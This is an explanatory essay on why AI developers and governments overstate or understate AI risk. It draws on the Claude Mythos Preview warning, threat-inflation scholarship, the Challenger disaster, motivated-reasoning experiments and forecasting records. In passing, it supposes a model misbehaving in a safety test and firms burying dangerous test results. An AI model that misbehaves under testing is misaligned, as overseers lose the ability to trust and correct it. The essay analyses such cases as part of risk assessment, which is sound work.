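# How AI developers and governments misjudge AI risk: sincere error and strategic interest

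## What counts as a mistaken belief about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, whether by helping people break into computer networks or make weapons, by failing in use, or by escaping human control. Much of what the public hears about these dangers comes from organisations with a stake in them. The companies that train the most capable models, called frontier developers, test their own products and publish the results. Governments buy those products, regulate them and compete with other governments over them. Both have sometimes overstated a danger and sometimes understated it. Some of these errors come from honest fear, ideology or institutional habit, others are meant to win money or lighter rules, and many lie in between, because people come to believe what suits them. It makes sense to ask why someone held a mistaken belief only after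 establishing that it was mistaken, which is often the harder task with AI.

### One warning, three readings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited access because Mythos was so good at finding security holes that the software industry needed time to prepare. It said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

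Simon Willison, an independent software developer, took this warning as sincere, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thought it was sincere but deluded, and NewsX's *Mythos drama* quotes him calling it "BS from self-delusion". The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, said that many smaller models were just as capable. In The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), Alex Stamos, of the startup Corridor, acknowledges a real threat from AI-driven hacking but also mocks Anthropic's "marketing schtick". That week the heads of the biggest American banks met the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to discuss the model, so people in power were already acting on the warning before anyone had settled whether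 it was accurate or sincere.

Stamos's position is consistent, because whether a claim is false, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker gains from it are separate questions. People who argue about AI risk tend to answer one and treat the other two as answered.

### Truth, belief and gain come apart

A claim about AI can benefit the developer and still be true. Anthropic stood to benefit from a reputation for building the most powerful model in the world. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that testing with Mythos found holes in secret US government systems in June 2026, and that the government confirmed it. The core of Anthropic's claim was therefore true, even if it was also advertising.

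Sincere fear can also be mistaken. During the Cold War, the United States lacked good information about how many missiles its enemy had, and it built up its own forces more than the real threat required. Lin (2012) quotes the later admission that the country had been "harboring fears that we didn't need to have". Lin adds that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be. A mistaken belief can then arise without anyone lying, if a reader takes the worst case for the likely one.

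A speaker can also leave a false impression using only true sentences. In a Cato Institute chapter on exaggerated threats, Benjamin Friedman imagines someone warning a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The warning is misleading because it leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on those slopes.

Who gains from a warning is also not always clear. *Against credulous AI hype* disagrees with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos alongside the company's finances. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, so keeping its best product off the market looks expensive, though the publicity might bring in more than the lost sales would have. Yann LeCun thinks such warnings don't pay. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has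 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, say that AI could kill everyone. He also calls Amodei "completely deluded". Richard Seymour wrote about the same period of extinction warnings, which AI researchers backed and the Pentagon rejected, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour argues that the warnings pay very well, because a machine that could destroy everyone is also worth enormous investment. LeCun and Seymour both think the danger is overblown, but they disagree completely about whether the executives believe their warnings and whether they gain from them.

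Even when a person clearly gains from a claim, they did not necessarily make it for that gain.

### Why falsehood is hard to show

The Mythos warning contains at least three claims: that the model can find serious holes, that other models cannot, and that a general release would do more harm than good. The June discoveries support the first. Evidence against the second came early. The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) reports that independent researchers showed existing systems finding the same holes, although finding a hole after being pointed at the right code shows less ability than finding it unaided. On the third, the security veteran Gary McGraw argued in the same article that hoarding such a tool leaves the real problem unsolved, because defenders need it too. People who call the warning "true" or "hype" are usually judging only one of these claims. *Are Mythos’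 cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence on the model's abilities, which can be done without judging Anthropic's motives.

Estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe can't be checked against past cases, and waiting helps less than one might expect. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and no catastrophe occurs. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second had given it 0.99, so an observer who began evenly split between them should now favour the second by only about 52 percent to 48. A catastrophe would have been much stronger evidence, favouring the first forecaster by ten to one, but nobody could learn from it if it caused human extinction.

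A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. If software firms use their head start to repair the holes that Mythos found, and few attacks follow, that won't show whether the warning was mistaken or the repairs worked.

Ordinary risk analysis lists possible events and assigns each a probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can complete the list for frontier AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. It proposes that analysts systematically imagine disasters and then examine them. This may well improve preparation, but it cannot show that a given estimate was too high. Researchers who study nuclear war have faced a similar problem for decades because there are so few outcomes to count. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) includes historical case studies among the methods for estimating that risk.

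### Three usable standards

Where outcomes are known, they are the plainest test of whether a belief was mistaken. The United States, for example, eventually learned how many missiles it faced. But a fear can be reasonable even if the feared event never happens, and a reckless bet can pay off. After 1945 many people expected a third world war, which never came. An essay on the blog of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) calls their concern "obviously justified" under the conditions of the time. It does object that hardly anybody considered the milder possibility that leaders who had just lived through one world war would try hard to avoid another.

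The evidence available at the time is therefore the better test of a belief. By this test, a mistaken belief about risk is one that overestimates or underestimates a danger's likelihood or size relative to the evidence then available. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applies this test to the case that President George W. Bush's administration made for invading Iraq in 2003. Virtually none of the administration's claims held up afterwards, and Kaufmann argues that the information needed to debunk nearly all of them existed before the war, inside and outside the government. For instance, an October 2002 intelligence estimate had concluded that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction.

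The main weakness of this test for AI is that outsiders mostly can't see a frontier developer's evaluation results. An outsider may therefore call a claim unsupported when the developer has unpublished evidence for it, or call it supported when unpublished evidence contradicts it.

One way to avoid some of this problem is to check whether people with similar knowledge but no stake in the answer judge the danger differently. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, does this with Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is strong evidence against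 the idea that companies invented the worry to sell things.

Comparing people who have a financial stake in AI with experts who don't can show what interest may have added to a judgment. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the worry is correct, because a whole profession can share an error that has nothing to do with money. Academics also have stakes, since a field that might end the world attracts grants and students. Disinterested experts are scarce among sceptics too. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

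### Where the two sides actually part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much of the disagreement about AI risk could be settled by checking facts today. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme whose guests include many leading voices on AI, using episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and decided. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

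The result was 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82 percent, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. On jobs the figure was 37 percent, so much of that debate is between people whose conclusions don't conflict. The researchers used the models to look for the root disagreements in each pair, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

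| Kind of premise | Share expected from what speakers talked about | Share of root disagreements on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Guests spent much of their time on facts but disagreed about them half as often as that would predict. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely, are a typical example. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

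So roughly two-thirds of the root disagreements concern questions that no outcome has yet settled. Researchers can still test causal claims, and forecasts can improve as evidence comes in. But for now, anyone who calls the other side's view of extinction plainly mistaken is mostly offering a competing forecast.

Koçak and colleagues designed their study to analyse the reasoning that speakers expressed, and they made no claims about speakers' motives. Their method assumes that speakers aim for coherence, "not necessarily honesty". The same argument would therefore produce the same diagram whether or not the guest believed it.

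### Threat inflation and playing down

Foreign policy scholars differ on whether "threat inflation" has to be intentional. Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, quoted in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify, which makes intention part of the definition. Friedman, in a Cato Institute chapter, defines it as "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger" and says it "need not involve lying". His definition is more useful here because an observer can call a statement inflated before knowing what the speaker believed.

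Kaufmann gives four signs, any one of which is enough:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions on questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard for evidence, easier on whatever supports the worst case;
- circular argument, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

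Of these signs, double standards and circular reasoning apply to AI better than distance from expert opinion or a run of worst-case judgments. Expert opinion on extinction varies so widely that almost no view falls outside its range. In Alexander's account, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, puts the risk at 10 to 50 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts it at about 80 percent, while LeCun isn't worried. A run of worst-case judgments is also weaker evidence for AI than it was for Iraq. Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda and its nuclear programme were separate matters, but someone who expects AI to improve very fast has a single reason to worry about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control all at once.

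Even in the Iraq case, people who agreed that the claims were exaggerated still disagreed about why. Kaufmann blames officials for choosing intelligence because it was politically useful. Friedman says much of the academic literature treats such failures as errors of perception. Two years after the invasion, in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann were still offering competing explanations of how public debate had failed.

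Playing down a risk is the opposite of exaggerating it, and means describing or assessing it in a way that understates the danger. The same people can do both. Kaufmann notes that the officials who exaggerated the Iraqi threat also promised that the occupation would be short and cheap. His signs of exaggeration also apply in reverse. People may be playing down a risk if they consistently assume the best case, or if they scrutinize alarming evidence more closely than reassuring evidence.

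People have interests in both overstating and understating AI risk, and often the same actor has both. A frontier developer may want its product to seem frighteningly powerful but still safe enough to buy. Its employees often hold shares, though some have walked away from them. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. His refusal is good evidence of what he believes, but not of whether AI will kill anyone. Investors want the companies they own to grow, so they may welcome a frightening capability and dislike a costly safety rule. Chip makers may play down a threat when the response to it would close off a market, like the export industries in Friedman's Cato Institute chapter. Legislators have to move a system that resists change, and warning of danger is one of the few ways to do it. Agencies whose budgets depend on a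 threat have reason to keep it looking large, and Friedman expects them to go on promoting it after it has shrunk.

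## How fear, ideology, routine and self-interest distort judgments of risk

Motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe something because it suits them, falls between honest error and deliberate misstatement. Most research on all three concerns wars, accidents and lawsuits, and much of it predates modern AI.

### Fear

*Hypotheses on Misperception*, a 1968 paper by the political scientist Robert Jervis, sets out fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread one another. The eighth is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis thought leaders had wrongly expected an attack more often than they had wrongly felt safe from a real aggressor.

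Misjudging a rival starts with ambiguous evidence about its intentions. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, so they see hostility in the evidence, and leaders accept that reading because it seems cautious. The leaders then arm their own country. Because they know they mean no harm, they don't expect to frighten anyone, and they take any reaction from the rival as proof of hostility. In 1950, as American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China wouldn't intervene to defend itself, because it understood that the United States was no threat. China did intervene, and American leaders put this down to its unremitting hostility. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, adds that people notice threatening acts more than friendly ones because threatening acts are more dramatic. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from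 Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression.

Training can have a similar effect. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. The experiment suggests that people who study a danger professionally will see more of it, though it doesn't show which group saw the pictures more accurately.

Suspicion can still be the right policy. Suppose that trusting an aggressor would do a country 100 units of harm, while arming against a peaceful neighbour would do 5. Arming is the better choice whenever the chance of aggression is above about 5 percent. A leader can therefore sensibly prepare for an attack that probably won't come, but would be wrong to conclude from the preparations that an attack is likely.

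Jervis bases his hypothesis on his judgment of many historical cases, not on a count. He also admits that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurate perceptions are when nothing goes wrong. The hypothesis is about human rivals, so it applies most directly to how governments see each other's AI programmes. Fear of AI itself works more through worst-case thinking. Fear should generally lead people to overstate a danger, even when they lose something by raising the alarm. But Jervis also describes "defensive avoidance", in which people refuse to take in a threat because it is too frightening.

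### Ideology

Few people have time to study every policy question. In his Cato Institute chapter, Friedman describes ideology as a shortcut that lets people derive many preferences from a few beliefs. Someone who thinks regulation usually does more harm than good can form opinions about licensing AI models, publishing their code and the chance of a catastrophe without looking into any of them.

One symptom of distorted judgment is that people's opinions on unrelated questions line up. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes this pattern in the debate over banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban thought that testing was a serious health hazard, that more tests would bring little military benefit, and that a treaty would lead to further arms control. Opponents disagreed on all three points, although the harm from fallout has no bearing on whether a test is militarily useful. If people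 had answered each question by tossing a coin, only a quarter would have taken the same side on all three. The pattern suggests distortion only if the questions are independent, and worries about different AI dangers are often related.

Ideology also affects how people read new evidence. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, and the Germans did invade. People rarely notice how much their expectations shape what they see, so they count each ambiguous event as independent confirmation and grow too confident. In laboratory studies that Jervis cites, people gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, but only about 75 percent of the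 ranges did.

Some resistance to contrary evidence is unavoidable. A scientist who abandoned a theory after every odd reading would make no progress. Jervis points out that the people who turned out to be right had also ignored or misread evidence against their views, so a person's unwillingness to reconsider a belief is weak evidence that the belief is false.

People change their minds when they see evidence that only one of the competing theories can explain. While Hitler demanded only areas with ethnically German populations, he might have wanted only to unite the Germans. His takeover of Czechoslovakia ruled that out and convinced the appeasers that someone had to stop him. A lot of the evidence about AI still fits more than one theory. When a model misbehaves in a safety test, a pessimist can conclude that models are dangerous, while an optimist can conclude that testing works.

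Jervis came to think that his early work had neglected ideology and emotion. In *Psychology and Security*, he writes that studying the Cold War convinced him that ideology mattered a great deal.

### Institutional routine

People also learn what to notice from their jobs. *Hypotheses on Misperception* describes an experiment in which executives from sales, accounting and production read the same data about a company and recommended what would be best for the company as a whole. Their answers still strongly reflected their own departments. The paper also describes how Washington warned the army commander at Pearl Harbor, ten days before the Japanese attack, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but people at Pearl Harbor were most worried about sabotage, so the commander took the warning to mean that.

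The best-known study of routine is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A pair of rubber rings sealed each joint between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that it had eroded one. They ran tests and calculated that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and there was a second ring behind it, so they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk.

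After this decision, the engineers treated damage within the new limit as normal. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and accepted that too. Every safe return seemed to support the earlier decisions. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

On 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast for the next morning, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching Challenger because cold could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the booster joints. NASA managers challenged the engineers' data, which were incomplete, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission found that O-rings had been damaged on every earlier launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 warmer launches. NASA already had this information,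 but nobody had made that comparison before the launch.

Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that doing so had led them to misjudge the danger. She had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, routine mostly leads people to play down danger, in small steps that they record openly because they see nothing to hide. A safety case, a developer's written argument that its model is safe enough to use, could drift in a similar way if each new model only has to look about as safe as the last.

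The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its management put it at 1 in 100,000. (NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.) The gap between the two estimates complicates Vaughan's account, and Feynman offered two explanations for it. Management may have wanted to reassure the government to keep the money coming, or it may have sincerely believed its figure because it was badly out of touch with its own engineers.

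### Strategic interest

Friedman thinks that scholars are too quick to conclude that leaders sincerely misperceive threats. That explanation makes experts on perception important, and it suggests remedies that threaten no powerful organisation, such as better intelligence and more sharing of information. Dishonesty is also hard to study because people hide it. In the Cato Institute chapter, he argues that nations misjudge threats mainly because leaders deliberately mislead the public. On this view, leaders first choose a policy and then look for a danger that justifies it.

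Friedman argues that exaggerated threats go unchallenged partly because the cost of responding to them is spread across so many people. A $1 billion weapons programme costs each American about $3, so hardly anyone will investigate whether the threat behind it is real, while the company that builds the weapon has a strong incentive to hire experts and make its case. Information about threats is also expensive to gather. Few organisations can track foreign missiles, so most of what the public hears comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it. Frontier AI developers have a similar advantage because they hold the test results for their own models.

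Friedman predicts how a country will react to a threat from who would gain and who would pay if it responded:

| Who gains from a response | Who pays for it | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A few, a lot each | Everyone, a little each | Expensive and aggressive |
| Everyone, a little each | A few, a lot each | Little or none |
| A few, a lot each | A few others, a lot each | Controversial but more balanced |
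| Everyone, a little each | Everyone, a little each | Indifferent |

If this is right, governments are likely to overstate the threat from foreign AI, because military AI programmes bring large gains to a few contractors at the taxpayer's expense. They are also likely to understate the danger from their own companies' products, because safety rules impose large costs on a few developers for everyone's benefit.

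The theory is better at predicting which claims will be most prominent than at showing that anyone is lying. Even Friedman accepts that new leaders, who grew up hearing exaggerated warnings, may repeat them because they believe them. An agency could also end up with alarmist staff simply because people who are already alarmed apply to work there.

Governments and companies often make mistakes that hurt themselves, which is evidence against explaining their misjudgments by self-interest alone. Nobody at NASA or Morton Thiokol gained from the loss of Challenger. Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 believing that the United States would settle for a limited war, and the mistake ruined them. This evidence is strongest when the people who made the mistake also suffered from it, because an error that harms a country or company can still benefit the people inside it who make the error.

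### Errors that suit the people who make them

In the 1930s, British leaders were terrified that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. They also misunderstood the German air force, whose main purpose was to support ground troops. Their fear hurt Britain by making it more reluctant to confront Hitler.

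Jervis uses this case to distinguish unmotivated errors from motivated ones. An unmotivated error is an innocent mistake in handling information, which people would correct if someone pointed it out. A motivated error is useful to the people who make it. The British had some innocent reasons for alarm, since German raids in the First World War had caused real panic. But they based nearly all their estimates on those few raids and never commissioned a competing study, even though so much of their policy depended on the figure.

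Jervis argues that the British didn't look harder at how destructive bombing would be because almost everyone found it useful to believe it would be devastating. He doesn't accuse any of them of lying. The Royal Air Force used the power of bombing to justify its existence as a separate service. Supporters of appeasement could argue that war would be unbearable, and that money should go to aircraft instead of to an army that might fight alongside France. Opponents could argue that Hitler was aggressive and that Britain needed to rearm.

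Jervis reports similar findings by Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, on governments that provoked their rivals: India before its 1962 war with China, the United States before China entered the Korean War, and the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis. Each government was so preoccupied with the consequences of backing down that it couldn't see how painful the rival's response would be. Jervis explains the Bush administration's forecasts of a short, cheap occupation of Iraq in the same way. He thinks that its members felt seriously threatened and that an honest estimate would have made it much harder to go ahead with the war. Kaufmann puts more weight on the administration's deliberate political use of intelligence.

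Historical cases can't easily settle such disputes because nobody assigned the interests at random, as experimenters can. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and randomly made half of them plaintiffs and half defendants. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle, the plaintiff would get what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560. Before bargaining, the students privately guessed the award and earned a reward for guessing well.

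In the 26 pairs who bargained normally, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap in their guesses was only $4,676, and 4 percent failed to settle. The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, but this did nothing. People expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

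The students had no reason to misstate their private guesses, since they were paid for accuracy and the other side never saw the guesses. Their role had changed what they believed, and it cost them money. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also found self-serving judgments of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which is useful evidence because students in a bargaining class may not behave like professionals. Expert witnesses show a similar bias. *More Than a Feelin'* reports that psychologists who think the prosecution has hired them give defendants higher risk scores than psychologists who think they are working for the defence, even when the facts are identical.

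Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 topics. The organisers randomly assigned each debater a side and allowed 15 minutes to prepare, with no research. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. One statement, for a debate on free movement in the European Union, was that more than 35 percent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates. The debaters also divided up to €10 between two charities.

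Fifteen minutes of preparation shifted debaters' beliefs. They thought factual claims were more likely to be true if the claims helped their side, and they thought their side had the better case. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the effect on charitable giving was weak. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't noticeably reduce the bias, and neither did raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as confident in their side.

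The effect was only about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, so people don't simply believe whatever their employer pays them to argue. But a company's lobbyist or safety spokesperson argues one side for years, and the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with time. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores. If belief makes people more persuasive, organisations may promote sincere advocates without looking for them.

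### How denial spreads

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled when one person's denial makes another's more likely. People in the model care about what eventually happens to them and about how they feel about the future while they wait for it, so bad news brings dread as well as a loss. Ignoring the news avoids the dread, but it also means continuing with something that will fail.

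Imagine two competing AI firms deciding whether to go ahead with a new system, which costs each of them 1. If both go ahead, each gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous, because an accident would damage the whole industry. A firm's own work accounts for 40 percent of that gain or loss, and its rival's work for the other 60 percent. Both firms start out 90 percent confident that the system is safe. Then both see a test result showing that it is dangerous. Each can accept the result and stop, or explain it away and continue. While they wait, hope or dread counts for 0.4 times the gain or loss they expect. In this simplified version of the model, a firm's total payoffs are:

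| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm accepts the result and stops | 0 | −8.4 |
| Firm explains it away and continues | −1 | −7.8 |

If the rival stops, a firm in denial spends 1, loses 4 from its own work and enjoys hope worth 4, for a total of −1. It would do better to accept the result. If the rival continues, a firm that stops still loses 6 and suffers another 2.4 in dread. A firm that continues spends 1 and loses 10, but gets 3.2 in hope, so denial is now the less painful choice. (Hope is worth less here because, when firms bury bad results, the absence of bad news proves little. The firm falls back on its original 90 percent confidence, which means an expected gain of 8 instead of 10.)

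Denial can spread in this way when

(1 − a) × L > (1 − q) × (G + L)

where a is the share of the outcome that comes from a firm's own work, G is the gain if the system is safe, L is the loss if it is dangerous, and q is the initial confidence that it is safe. The left side is the damage a firm suffers when its rival continues, which is 6 in this example. The right side is the amount by which buried bad news reduces the expected gain that a firm can hope for, which is 2. When the inequality holds, there is a range of weights on hope and dread for which universal realism and universal denial are both stable. In the example that range runs from about 0.36 to 0.5. Bénabou calls the principle "mutually assured delusion".

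This differs from an ordinary race, where a firm understands the danger but continues because stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage. In the example, a firm whose rival continues would have material losses of 6 if it stopped and 11 if it continued. It continues because it can't bear to believe the test result. The model shows that such a trap is possible among otherwise rational people. Whether any AI developer is in one depends on how much its leaders value hope, which is very hard for outsiders to observe.

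### People with nothing at stake

Interest can't explain every error about AI, because people without any make large ones too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The institute rewarded accuracy. By mid-2025 it could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

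| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters, who generally had less connection to AI than the experts, were further off on all four. They weren't simply pessimistic about technology, because both groups expected too much progress on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

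Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have got all four AI results wrong, so they aren't independent mistakes. Underestimating what AI can do is also somewhat different from underestimating its danger. Still, if a company or government had published the superforecasters' numbers, critics could easily have accused it of playing down AI to avoid regulation.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how much danger they thought humanity faced over the rest of the century. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

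## How to tell a sincere error from a strategic one

Honest and dishonest people both make mistakes that happen to suit them. An observation helps distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other.

### What a motive is worth as evidence

Suppose an AI executive has exaggerated a danger, and an observer thinks it equally likely that he believed his claim and that he didn't. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The observer then notices that the claim benefits the executive's company. Deliberate misstatements nearly always benefit the speaker, say 95 percent of the time. But perhaps 80 percent of an executive's sincere mistakes do too, because people tend to join companies whose products they believe in, and press offices choose which of their beliefs to publicise. The observer should multiply the odds by the ratio of those two figures:

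odds of misstatement = 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 1.19

This raises the probability of a deliberate misstatement from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

Now the observer finds an essay in which the executive made the same claim as a student, before he had any stake in AI. Perhaps 40 percent of sincere speakers would have left a record like this, but only 5 percent of insincere ones:

odds of misstatement = 1.19 × (0.05 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.15

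The probability falls to 13 percent. If the observer had searched and found no such record, it would have risen to 65 percent, a smaller change because most sincere speakers wouldn't have left one either.

A motive is stronger evidence of a strategic error when sincere errors rarely benefit the speaker. If only 20 percent of sincere errors did, noticing the benefit would have raised the probability that the error was strategic from 50 percent to 83 percent. Errors that hurt the speaker suggest sincerity. With the original figures, an executive's error is four times as likely to hurt his company if it is sincere (20 percent against 5).

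Accusations of motive are also easy to reverse. Critics can accuse safety researchers of exaggerating the danger to protect their jobs, or developers of playing it down to protect their profits. Since a developer can gain from either alarm or calm, a critic can find a selfish motive whatever the company says, and finding one is no evidence of whether the company was sincere. The accusation is useful only if it includes a prediction that could prove false, for example that a company will tell investors its model is revolutionary and tell legislators that it is ordinary software.

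### Six tests

| Test | What would suggest a strategic misstatement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements | The speaker says something different in private | Private records are rarely open, and careful people write little down |
| Personal money | The speaker's own money is on the other side | Some dangers leave nothing to bet on |
| Timing | The speaker adopted the view when it began to pay | People choose jobs that fit their existing views |
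| Disinterested experts | Informed people with no stake judge the danger differently | Such people can be scarce, or wrong |
| Budgets | Each agency errs in the direction that brings it money | Agencies also differ in training and outlook |
| Contrary evidence | The speaker loses an argument and finds a new one for the same policy | People who are right also resist contrary evidence |

None of these tests is decisive, and some can reveal self-interest without showing that anyone lied. If an agency's errors favor its budget, for instance, its analysts may be lying, or they may have come to believe what suits their employer. What people say in private and do with their own money is better evidence of what they believe.

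The timing of a person's views is easy to misread. Someone who feared AI for years before founding an AI company was probably sincere at the start, but the company may since have given them reasons not to reconsider. A sudden change of view is also ambiguous. If a developer becomes less worried just before a vote on a costly safety law, the change looks strategic, unless new test results came out that same month.

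Three historical cases show how much the tests can reveal when the records are open.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists forecast

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares what the oil company's scientists expected with what the company told the public. It draws on 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that the scientists wrote or co-wrote. Seven of the internal documents and five of the papers contain a total of 16 forecasts of global warming, 12 of them from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues. The study checks the forecasts against measured temperatures up to 2019 and compares them with 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists.

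| | ExxonMobil scientists | Academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming forecast, per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the forecasts | ±21% | ±16% |

A skill score of 100 percent means a perfect forecast, and zero means a forecast no better than assuming temperatures wouldn't change. Ten of the company's 16 forecasts matched the measured warming within the margin of error. Of the other six, four were too low and two too high.

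The company's leaders said publicly that nobody could make such forecasts. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said projections of future climate relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An Exxon forecast from 1982 had put the difference at 1.3°C.

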